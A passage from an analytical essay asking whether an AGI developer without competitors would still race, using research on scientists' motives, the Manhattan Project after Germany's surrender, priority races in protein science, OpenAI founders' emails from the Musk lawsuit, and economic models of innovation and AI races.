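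The figures for motives barely changed when Sauermann and Cohen accounted for how long people worked, so longer hours explain little of the link. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that curious people choose different projects or think harder about them. Hours still mattered in their own right, with predicted output peaking at about 59 hours a week, 87% higher than at 40 hours.

Suppose that researchers at one of today's companies work 59 hours a week because a rival is close behind, and would go back to 40 if the rival disappeared. On these figures, each of them would then produce 1 / 1.87, or 53%, of what they did before. An extra standard deviation of curiosity would raise that only to about 64%, and people who already rate challenge at 3.75 out of 4 have little room for more. This estimate is rough because it relies on a correlation, and people who work long hours may differ in other ways. AI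 agents, which can work around the clock, also now do much of the work at frontier developers. But the estimate shows how a laboratory could keep all its curious people and still slow down.

The data also have weaknesses. The five years of patents began before people were asked about their motives, so success may have shaped their answers, although most gave the same rating for challenge two years later. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, and the survey is more than twenty years old. *Fire in the Belly?* (Sauermann, 2017), a later study of over 10,000 US employees in research and development, found that people at start-ups cared less about salary and job security, and more about independence, than those at established firms. They also produced more patents, partly because they were more willing to take risks. A developer with no rivals and no prospect of any would be a very secure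 employer, so over time it might attract a different sort of researcher.

### Curious about what?

Hassabis describes himself as a scientist first. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he recalls being obsessed as a child with the nature of time, gravity and consciousness, and says he has always seen AI as a possible tool for answering such questions. His curiosity is about nature, and AGI is a means of satisfying it. Other researchers are curious about intelligence itself, and building AGI is their way of studying it.

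Someone who wants to know what time is, and believes that AGI could find out, has a real reason to hurry. People live for about eighty years, so a fifty-year-old physicist would probably die before a forty-year project produced the answer. The mission motive creates the same urgency about finding cures. Curiosity also has a similar limit, because nobody would learn the answer if humanity went extinct, and a three-year delay would still leave the physicist time to read the results.

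Someone who enjoys working things out has less reason to hurry, and might even prefer that AGI came late. Hassabis says nothing thrills him more than discovering something for the first time. A machine that discovered everything first would take that pleasure away. AI systems already prove theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and some researchers may well feel that this takes the satisfaction out of their work.

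Curious people also take detours. Hassabis's team took on a fifty-year-old problem in biology, the structure of proteins, and then spent a year predicting the shapes of all 200 million proteins known to science. The work was worthwhile, but it was not the obvious next step for a company that cared only about the date of AGI. He also proposes training a model on nothing written after 1910 to see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A developer without competitors might run that experiment, but would probably not spend much computing power on it if a rival were three months behind.

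The people in Sauermann and Cohen's study valued independence almost as highly as challenge. Researchers who choose their own problems will not all choose the ones on the shortest route to AGI. Some will study why existing models behave as they do, or work on alignment. These problems are also hard and interesting, and curiosity does not lead researchers towards capabilities work in particular.

### Los Alamos after Germany dropped out

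The Manhattan Project is a strong counterexample to the view that rivalry explains haste. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up on building one, and it surrendered on 8 May 1945. Work at Los Alamos went on. The first test took place on 16 July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, 90 days after the German surrender.

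Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, asked to leave once he knew the German project had ended, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) tried to explain why the others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the project should have stopped, but were afraid of damaging their careers.

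That seems to strongly support Oppenheimer's remark, and Rotblat had no wish to flatter anyone. But he was describing only the scientists with a social conscience, whom he calls a minority. Most, he says, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how their work was used. He was also writing forty years later, and relied on conversations from before he announced his departure or from long afterwards, because he was not allowed to discuss the subject in between.

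The ban also kept other scientists from following Rotblat's example, because they didn't know he had left on principle. When he asked to go, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The accusation collapsed because the agents had invented conversations on dates that Rotblat could easily check. Even so, he had to tell colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. The fact that only one scientist resigned on principle is therefore weaker evidence of the pull of the physics than it seems.

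Robert Wilson, who led one of the laboratory's research divisions, later said he would like to think that he could have walked away when Germany fell, and that he could not understand why he had not. The idea of leaving was "not in the air". He sounds more like a man who was busy, among other busy people, and did not stop to ask whether he should leave than like one driven by curiosity.

The scientists seem to have sped up, rather than merely carried on, after the surrender of Germany, the rival they had set out to beat. Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that he did not think the laboratory had ever worked harder at going faster than between the German surrender and the use of the bomb.

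The Manhattan Project had other reasons to hurry, though. The United States was still at war with Japan. Japan was not about to build an atomic bomb, but people were dying every day, and anyone who believed the bomb would end the war could argue that delay meant more deaths, just as directly as people now argue that delaying AGI means more deaths from disease. The scientists also did not set the schedule. They worked for General Leslie Groves, and Rotblat remarks that nobody would have expected Groves to wind up the project because Germany had lost. The government wanted the test result in time for President Truman's talks with Stalin at Potsdam, and the test took place the day before they began.

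By then the government had also spent most of the money. It had built the factories that made the uranium and plutonium, and the remaining work cost much less. It can make sense to finish a project that is nearly done for reasons that would not have justified starting it, and people who have spent years on something tend to want to finish it whether or not it makes sense.

The Soviet Union had also replaced Germany as the rival. In March 1944, Rotblat heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying each day in the fight against Germany. He also spent mornings listening to the physicist Niels Bohr worry about a future arms race between East and West. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1945, but some of the people in charge expected it to build one, which made it a potential entrant in the terms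 used earlier for AI. Los Alamos in the summer of 1945 therefore doesn't show the effect of removing all competitors, and we cannot say how fast its scientists would have worked without the war, Groves or the Soviet Union. My guess is that many of them would have gone back to their universities.

### The bomb's builders and AI's builders

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Roberto Tallarita (2026) went back to Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to understand why people at AI companies keep building something that they think might destroy civilisation. He found that the physicists' reasons were much like theirs. One was that discovery is inevitable. Oppenheimer held that people find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them, not because they are useful. Another was that the enemy would build the bomb. In 1940 the Birmingham physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls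 wrote that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians, but that Germany might be developing one and the best reply was to have one too.

These reasons overlap. James Chadwick, who later led the British team at Los Alamos, realised in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable because other physicists would soon have the same ideas and some country would act on them. He began taking sleeping pills, and was still taking them 28 years later. His argument depended on a belief about rivals, and would have lost its force if he had known that no other country would ever try.

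Tallarita also describes people who understand a danger without quite believing in it. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy in the atom could destroy the earth, but he did not think this likely. Tallarita admits to a similar disbelief. He read Bostrom's book on superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered his friends about the risk ever since, but has not changed his life because of it. Such disbelief could explain much of what people attribute to curiosity. Hinton may have found discovery irresistible in 2015, or he may just have found it hard to take seriously a danger as distant as 2070.

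AI researchers can resign in public. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that both it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 100 million views within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right but stayed at the company. Secrecy may have kept scientists at work at Los Alamos, but it cannot explain why researchers like Hubinger stay. Their staying doesn't show that curiosity is the motive, though, because a safety researcher may stay to reduce the danger, and everyone at these companies still has competitors.

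Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will almost certainly build it. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, draws the opposite lesson from the same history, that scientists have considerable influence and a responsibility to use it. Both could be right, since scientists who cannot prevent a technology may still be able to delay it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The comparison does break down in one relevant way, because the physicists' curiosity had a natural end in the test, whereas AI researchers can always train another model, and each one raises new questions.

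### Persistence without haste

Curiosity explains very well why people keep working on a problem. Neural network researchers, including Hinton, struggled for decades to make the technique work on limited hardware. Then, from about 2010, large collections of data and cheap processors designed for video games made it far more effective. Progress sped up because of the new data and processors, as the researchers had been curious all along.

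The atomic bomb began in much the same way. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". According to The New Yorker, Leo Szilard read this in the paper the next day, went for an irritated walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He was not competing with a rival. But nobody built a bomb for another twelve years. Part of the delay was scientific, because for the first five years physicists did not know of a suitable reaction. Even after they found one, it took a wartime government to pay for the factories. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, estimates that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and that several countries would then probably have built it.

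In AI the gap between having an idea and paying to test it is at least as wide. A curious researcher can think of a better training method in an afternoon, but testing it at full scale takes a data centre full of chips that someone has to buy. Investors who fund computing deals as large as OpenAI's do not do so because a question is interesting. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* that Hinton himself now says companies are thinking about short-term profits and not about where AI will end up.

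A lone developer with a profitable product could spend its profits on whatever questions interested its researchers. The researchers would press for more computing power, as researchers generally do, and might get it. But the people who controlled the money would decide, and they would need their own reason to spend it quickly.

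## Ambition: which personal goals need a rival

AGI founders and their investors often have personal goals. Some of these goals depend on outdoing rivals, so they stop being urgent once no competitors remain. Ambition would keep a lone developer in a hurry only if its leaders had goals that didn't require beating anyone and wanted to reach them soon.

### Wealth, power and a deadline

A founder can get rich without a rival, and the owner of the only AI company would probably be richer than the owner of one among several. But founders have not had to finish AGI to make their fortunes. Brockman's stake in OpenAI became worth billions of dollars while the company was still working towards AGI, because investors paid for the prospect of it. To keep this kind of wealth, a founder has to show enough progress for investors to keep believing in that prospect, which may require much less than the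 greatest possible speed.

Some leaders may care more about power. The essay Keep the Future Human argues that companies want to control who gets AGI and how people use it, and to benefit from what it produces. A developer without rivals would have more of that control than any company has today. Its leader could still lose that control by losing the company before AGI arrives or by building an AGI that nobody can control.

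Suppose a leader who wants power has a 5% chance each year of losing the company, and an AGI built today would have an 80% chance of staying under control. Waiting a year multiplies the leader's chance of being in charge of a controlled AGI by 0.95, so the wait is worthwhile only if it raises the 80% to more than 84.2%, a gain of 4.2 percentage points. If an uncontrolled AGI would kill everyone, that is more than five times the break-even gain for someone who only wanted to save lives, which was about 0.75 points. With only a 1% yearly chance of losing the company, the leader's break-even gain drops to 0.8 points. So the wish for power can make leaders hurry without any competitor, but mainly those who feel insecure. Altman has some reason to feel insecure, since his board fired him in November 2023 before taking him back within days.

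A founder may also want to build AGI within their lifetime. About 0.5% of American men aged 50 die each year, so for a fifty-year-old who expects AGI in five years, a three-year delay adds little risk of dying first. If AGI were thirty years away, the same delay would fall in the founder's eighties, when about 6% die each year. This motive weakens as AGI gets closer, so it might explain rushing in 2010 better than rushing now.

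### Being first

The sociologist Robert Merton attributed scientists' race for priority, meaning credit for making a discovery first, to the way science rewards them. In his account, scientists who publish a result give it away, and the only property they keep in it is other people's recognition that they found it. That recognition goes mostly to whoever was first, so even a modest scientist has reason to race.

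The race is often against a particular person. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, discusses James Watson's memoir of finding the structure of DNA, in which Watson writes openly about wanting a Nobel Prize and having to defeat a champion rival, the chemist Linus Pauling. If Pauling had given up, Watson could still have wanted the prize, but he could have taken longer to win it.

If all its competitors were removed, a developer would be first whenever it finished. Its founder would still have a reason to finish, since becoming famous for AGI requires building it, but that is no reason to finish this year instead of in five years.

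Charles Darwin's career shows how much difference a rival can make. He wrote a long essay on natural selection in 1844 but left it unpublished, partly because he needed more evidence and expected hostility. He knew of no competitor until 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript with nearly the same theory. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* within about eighteen months.

Darwin had a rival before he knew he had one, and Merton thought this was normal. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's hypothesis that every discovery is in principle a multiple, meaning that several people would make it independently. A founder who believes this would keep hurrying to be first even without a known competitor, and would stop hurrying only if sure that nobody else could enter the field.

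### What coming second costs

The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scientists lose when someone beats them to a discovery. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publication, and the archive usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, so two teams can work out the structure of the same protein without knowing about each other.

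Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. They counted the team whose structure came out first as the winner. Both teams had already finished their work, so differences in what happened to them afterwards should mostly reflect which came out first. The winners were hard to predict from the teams' records, which eases the concern that better laboratories won more often and so exaggerated the penalty for losing.

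The losing papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but they still collected 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Reputation also protected prominent losers. When a little-known laboratory beat a prominent one, the winner got only 46% of the citations. Newcomers who lost suffered most, with 34% fewer citations to their later work.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen if a rival was working on the same protein.

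| | What scientists expected | What the archive showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival wins between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

The expected loss is the chance of losing multiplied by the share of citations lost. It was about 16% based on what the scientists believed, but 0.6% based on the actual record. The scientists therefore overestimated it by a factor of about 25, at least at this late stage. If AI founders make the same mistake, some of their haste comes from overestimating the threat from rivals, and even a weak or imaginary competitor could keep them hurrying.

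Coming second might matter far more with AGI than with a protein, if the winner could use AGI to stay permanently ahead. But it might matter less, since today's second-best developer has plenty of customers.

### How rivalry changes the work

In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether competition makes scientists faster and more careless. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from collecting the data to depositing the structure. The quality of these structures, judged by measures such as how well they fitted the experimental data, was 0.7 standard deviations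 lower.

Important proteins might be harder to map well. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded groups whose job was to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. Scientists in these groups cared less about publishing first, and published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. They took slightly longer over important proteins than over others. From the difference between the two groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition speeds up work on important proteins by more than four months, or 20%, and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

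In an experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that another team was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. The scientists who expected a rival planned fewer checks and said they would finish in 11 months, while the rest said 17. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found the same effect on speed in fields from ecology to physics.

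If competition cuts a project's time by 20%, the project would take 25% longer without it. If competition cuts the time from 17 months to 11, the project would take 55% longer without it. By this measure, scientists without rivals work at roughly 65% to 80% of the speed of scientists with them, so an AGI project that would take five years with competition would take six to eight without it.

That is slower but still fairly fast. The estimate should be treated with caution, though, because people may not do what they say they would in a survey, and the scientists would still have had grants to renew and promotions to win. Biologists who work less also don't reduce spending on data centres, the largest expense in AI. Removing rivals could slow an AI company much more if its investors also lost their reason to spend.

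The structural-genomics groups, however, finished more than a year sooner than ordinary laboratories on average. They had more people on each structure, tended to study simpler proteins, and did not have to wait for a paper. They also had a mission to put results into the public domain. So people who care little about priority can work quickly, given money and a purpose. But these groups did not rush their most important projects, and AGI would be a lone AI company's most important project.

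Some of the speed gained from competition was also wasted, because improving a rushed structure usually meant repeating the whole experiment, which cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on these repeat experiments since the archive opened in 1971.

### What OpenAI's founders wanted

AI companies have nothing like the Protein Data Bank, but a lawsuit has made some of their founders' private writing public. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its other founders of betraying its charitable purpose. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released emails, begins with a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do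 it first".

Taken at face value, Altman's argument would give him no reason to start building AGI if nobody else was going to build it. It also requires only that Google not win, so the winner could be someone other than him. A month later, however, he proposed a mission "to create the first general AI" and suggested himself, Musk and three others to govern it. He also suggested that the researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built, which would be surprising if he wanted to use money to speed them up.

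In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a victory for it would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Three days earlier he had asked them to give OpenAI a strong sense of urgency, because it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He was recommending as a policy what Hill and Stein's biologists had done by mistake. These emails connect haste with competition more directly than most public statements do, and suggest that Musk would have felt much less pressure if DeepMind had closed.

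In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing and began to discuss a for-profit company. According to OpenAI's account of the negotiations, published with many of the emails (OpenAI, 2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and absolute control. In one email Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly as the board grew, and that if all the other directors opposed him and his co-founders, "we should probably lose".

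Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were still worried. On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", warning that the plan could leave Musk with absolute control over AGI. Musk had told them that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, and thought it made no sense to let Musk be able to create one.

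They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the hope of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their own decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

The people in this exchange argued about who would control AGI, not how fast to build it. The argument took weeks of negotiation and put their funding at risk. If ambition for power affected OpenAI's speed at all that autumn, it slowed the work.

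### Brockman's private notes

Fortune (2026) reports that in 2017, during the same dispute, Brockman wrote in his private notes that this was their only chance "to get out from Elon", and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Neither wanting a billion dollars nor wanting to choose for himself requires a rival, though the second did require getting away from Musk.

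The ambition in another passage is plainly positional. In November 2017 Musk, who was still on OpenAI's board, doubted that anyone would give it the billions it needed. Brockman wrote that if they succeeded, they would have shown Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at". People compete with colleagues as well as with other companies, and removing every competing company would leave the colleagues in place. Sutskever had described a similar rivalry inside Google, where he had heard that work at one AI laboratory, Google Brain, used up the computing quotas of another, DeepMind. Such rivalries might keep individual researchers working hard, but they can also make people fight over resources that a single team would have shared.

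Brockman's only remark about speed in the November notes was that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster"; he thought OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." In the same email he proposed expanding from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. Musk was his most important donor and had just said that OpenAI was failing, so Brockman may have expressed both the caution and the plans for growth partly to appeal to Musk.

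### What the trial left open

The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, the jury made no finding about anyone's motives. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the jurors never considered whether the founders had broken their promises in order to enrich themselves. They also did not reach OpenAI's accusation that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

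The documents themselves are better evidence, but Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each chose extracts to suit their case. Musk's filing quoted Brockman's conclusion that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a kind of for-profit company with a public purpose. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed the next sentence, in which Brockman says they also want to get back to work. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes could be read in several ways, some of them perhaps innocent.

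Extracts like these show that Brockman thought about making a billion dollars at a time when he had no audience to impress. They don't show how often he thought about it, or whether it affected what he did. The rest of his notes may be mostly about neural networks, which lawyers in a case about money would have no reason to quote. The public also has no comparable record for Amodei or Hassabis, so OpenAI's founders may look more ambitious than their competitors only because a lawsuit made their private records public.

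### Why a lone developer would not stay alone

OpenAI began as a response to Google. Four of its founders exchanged the "Honest Thoughts" emails: Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Brockman. Altman and Brockman stayed to run OpenAI, and the other two founded competitors. Musk left in 2018 and started xAI in March 2023. Sutskever took part in the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next year. Amodei had already left with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. According to Axios, he presents it as a safer version of what came before.

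So distrust of the leader and the wish to lead have produced a new company every few years. People would have more reason for both if one developer had no competitors. The further ahead it was, the more power its leader would expect to hold, and the more that would alarm anyone who doubted the leader's judgement. Its own senior staff would be best able to start a rival, because they would know its methods and could attract investors.

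Even if each senior colleague is unlikely to leave and start a rival, the chance that at least one will can be high. Suppose a lone developer has 20 senior people who could each raise the money for a rival, and each has a 5% chance of leaving to do so in a given year. The chance that none leaves is 36% after one year (0.95 to the power of 20) and 13% after two. These numbers are illustrative, and a newcomer would need time to catch up. But Martin counted xAI among the four leading American developers three and a half years after it started. The leader of a lone developer might therefore hurry to build a lead before a colleague left to start a rival.

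The leader could make departures less likely by sharing power. In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported that Brockman and Sutskever considered it non-negotiable that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. Staff who trusted such a guarantee would have less reason to found a rival for safety's sake, but it would not satisfy someone who simply wanted to be in charge.

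Under full removal, a law or a monopoly on chips would prevent people who distrust the leader from leaving to compete, so they would have to fight him inside the company. The fighting might slow the work, as it did in 2017, or speed it up if the leader wanted to finish AGI before the next attempt to oust him.

### Were they worried about safety instead?

The founders could object that this account mistakes concern for ambition. If you believe AGI is dangerous and the people closest to building it are careless, starting a more careful company may be the responsible thing to do, whatever it does for your reputation. Altman wrote in emails from 2015 that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Sutskever and Brockman expressed their worry about an AGI dictatorship privately, in an email they were afraid to send.

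A founder who mainly wants AGI to be safe and a founder who wants to lead should act differently when somebody trustworthy is ahead. The first should be content to follow, or to help, as OpenAI's charter promises to do in some circumstances, while the second would keep trying to overtake. Founding a company does not show which motive a founder has, because both recommend it. Neither does slowing down when a distrusted rival disappears, since a founder who feared DeepMind and a founder who wanted to beat it could both relax if it closed.

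That situation has seldom arisen, partly because founders who want to lead can easily convince themselves that nobody else can be trusted. We can look instead at what founders are willing to give up. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they would surrender their shares and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, to work with him. This counts in their favour, although Musk never accepted the offer, so they didn't have to give anything up. Somebody worried about safety should also want limits that bind their own successors. OpenAI says that when the founders discussed succession, Musk surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. If that is accurate, it is hard to explain as a safety measure, but the claim comes from a company he was suing.

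Calling for restraint is weaker evidence. In March 2023, the month xAI began, Musk signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. He may well have feared those models, but a pause would also have helped a newcomer catch up. A founder's support for a slowdown would be stronger evidence if the founder were in the lead, or if the slowdown left a competitor permanently ahead.

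The ambition to beat rivals is less of an obstacle to a joint slowdown than it seems, at least for the leading developer. If every developer halves its speed, the leader still finishes first, but a few years later. Founders in second and third place are harder to persuade, because they would be agreeing to stay behind for longer.

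## Money: what a developer without rivals would gain from speed

However much founders and researchers want AGI soon, somebody has to pay for the data centres. Investors pay partly because they expect the first company to reach AGI to take most of the profit. If only one company could ever reach it, it would get those profits whenever it finished, so its owners would need another reason to pay to finish sooner.

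### The replacement effect

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what a monopolist and a competitive industry would gain from the same invention. The monopolist gains less, because it already earns a profit that the invention would replace. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a lone AI company earns $10 billion a year from its present model and would earn $25 billion a year from a better one that would cost $180 billion to develop. At a 10% discount rate, a steady income is worth ten times its yearly amount. The better model would add $15 billion a year, worth $150 billion, so the company would not build it. A newcomer with no existing profit to lose would gain the full $25 billion a year, worth $250 billion, and would build it.

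An incumbent's existing profits only slightly reduce its incentive to build AGI itself, if AGI is as valuable as its developers expect. If AGI would raise annual profits from $10 billion to $1,000 billion, the incumbent would gain $990 billion and a newcomer with no existing profits would gain $1,000 billion, a difference of 1%.

The lack of rivals matters much more for the models on the way to AGI than for AGI itself. Suppose the next model would raise the lone company's annual profits from $10 billion to $12 billion, a gain of $2 billion. If a rival were about to release something just as good, a company that skipped the upgrade might lose most of its customers, so the same upgrade could be worth nearly $12 billion a year. A lone developer would therefore skip many of the models that companies now rush to finish. It could still aim straight for AGI, but it would have to pay for years of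 research without much new revenue.

Profits from an older business can have the same effect, which may be one reason Google was slow to release chatbots.

### The threat of entry

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) how a potential entrant changes a monopolist's decision. Suppose that, in the example of the $180 billion model, a newcomer will build it if the incumbent does not, and will take all the incumbent's customers. The incumbent then chooses between earning $25 billion a year with the model and nothing without it, instead of between $25 billion and $10 billion. Building the model is now worth $250 billion to the incumbent, which is more than it costs, so it goes ahead.

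The incumbent may even be willing to pay more than the newcomer. Suppose that after entry the newcomer would earn $20 billion a year and the incumbent would keep $2 billion. Their combined earnings would be less than the $25 billion the incumbent earns alone, because they would compete on price. The newcomer would pay up to $200 billion for the new model, while the incumbent would pay up to $230 billion to avoid losing $23 billion a year.

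A monopolist that expects a challenger has nearly the same reason to invest as a company that already has one. But it need not hurry if the challenger is far off. If nobody could enter the market for five years, the monopolist could take most of that time. A real lone developer might not think it had that long, since senior staff at AI companies have tended to leave and found competitors.

### What a year's delay costs

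These examples address whether a company invests, but speed depends on when it invests. Suppose the better model costs only $120 billion. The lone incumbent would gain $30 billion by building it now ($150 billion minus $120 billion). If it waits a year, the same gain is worth $27.3 billion in present value, so the delay costs it less than $3 billion.

If a rival has a 50% chance of taking the whole market during that year, waiting is worth about $68 billion, which comes from one more year of the old profit and a 50% chance of the new one. Building at once is worth $130 billion ($250 billion minus $120 billion). The delay therefore costs about $62 billion, more than twenty times as much as without the rival.

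Waiting can even be profitable when the company does not know how much the new model will earn. Suppose the newcomer facing a cost of $180 billion will earn either $40 billion or $10 billion a year, with equal chances. The average is still $25 billion, so building now is worth $70 billion. But if the newcomer will learn which figure is right in a year, it can wait and build only if the figure is $40 billion. Waiting gives it a 50% chance of a one-time gain of $220 billion in a year, which is worth $100 billion today. A newcomer without competitors should therefore wait, even though building now would also be profitable.

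*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning, known as real options, to AGI. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces companies to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. A lone developer would never be in that region, because it could decline to invest. But it has a reason to wait only if it would learn something by waiting. Much of what a developer wants to know about AGI's value and danger comes from building better models, so the same reasoning might favour going ahead in small steps over stopping.

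### One developer in the race models

Economists and others have built several models of the race to AGI. Most predict that a lone developer would be slow or careful, but that prediction follows partly from their assumptions.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine *n* teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, so *e* measures how much it minds losing the race.

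When nobody knows how capable any team is, each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), two teams take complete precautions, while five still have a 60% chance of disaster.

The formula assumes at least one rival, so it does not apply to a lone team. A lone team finishes first whatever it does, so its expected payoff is just *s*. It maximizes *s* by taking complete precautions, which prevent disaster.

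That result depends on the model ignoring when AGI arrives. Success is worth 1 whether it comes next year or in thirty years, so a lone team loses nothing by taking precautions. Suppose instead that complete precautions would delay AGI enough to lose a fraction *d* of its value, and partial precautions would lose proportionately less. The lone team's expected payoff becomes *s*(1 − *ds*). Complete precautions are still best as long as *d* is no more than one half. If *d* is 0.8, the best choice is *s* = 0.625, and the lone team accepts a 37.5% chance of disaster. A delay of 23 years would halve AGI's value to someone who discounts the future at 3% a year, but at 20% a year a delay of less than four years would be enough.

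The RAND model has the same gap. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe two countries choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. A country at the baseline pace has a chance *x*, less than one half, of beating an accelerating rival. A country that accelerates against a slower rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

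If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If *c* is 1, both countries accelerate and get 6 each, when they could have had 7. If *c* is 2, neither would accelerate alone, but each would accelerate if it expected the other to.

A lone country would be first at either pace. Its payoff would be 10 if it went slowly and 10 − *c* if it accelerated, so it would never accelerate. In this model, acceleration affects who gets AGI but not when it arrives. Even in a second version, where the countries choose again in every round, the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is the same at both paces.

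We can add a term *d* for the value of having AGI sooner, either because the country is impatient or because delay does harm. A country facing a slower rival then accelerates if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *d* is more than *c*, while a lone country accelerates if *d* alone is more than *c*. With *c* = 2 and *d* = 0.5, rivals race (2.3 is more than 2), but a lone country does not accelerate (0.5 is less than 2). With *d* = 3, a country accelerates with or without a rival.

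The second version also includes the returns that countries earn from ordinary progress before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, a country can expect four rounds of such returns. A lone country with *c* = 1 would then accelerate if that earned it more than an extra 0.25 per round. So revenue from better products could be a reason for speed even without a prize for being first, although the replacement effect makes that revenue smaller for a company with no rivals.

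### From four firms to one

A small model with the same elements as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, but with invented numbers, shows how much the number of firms could matter.

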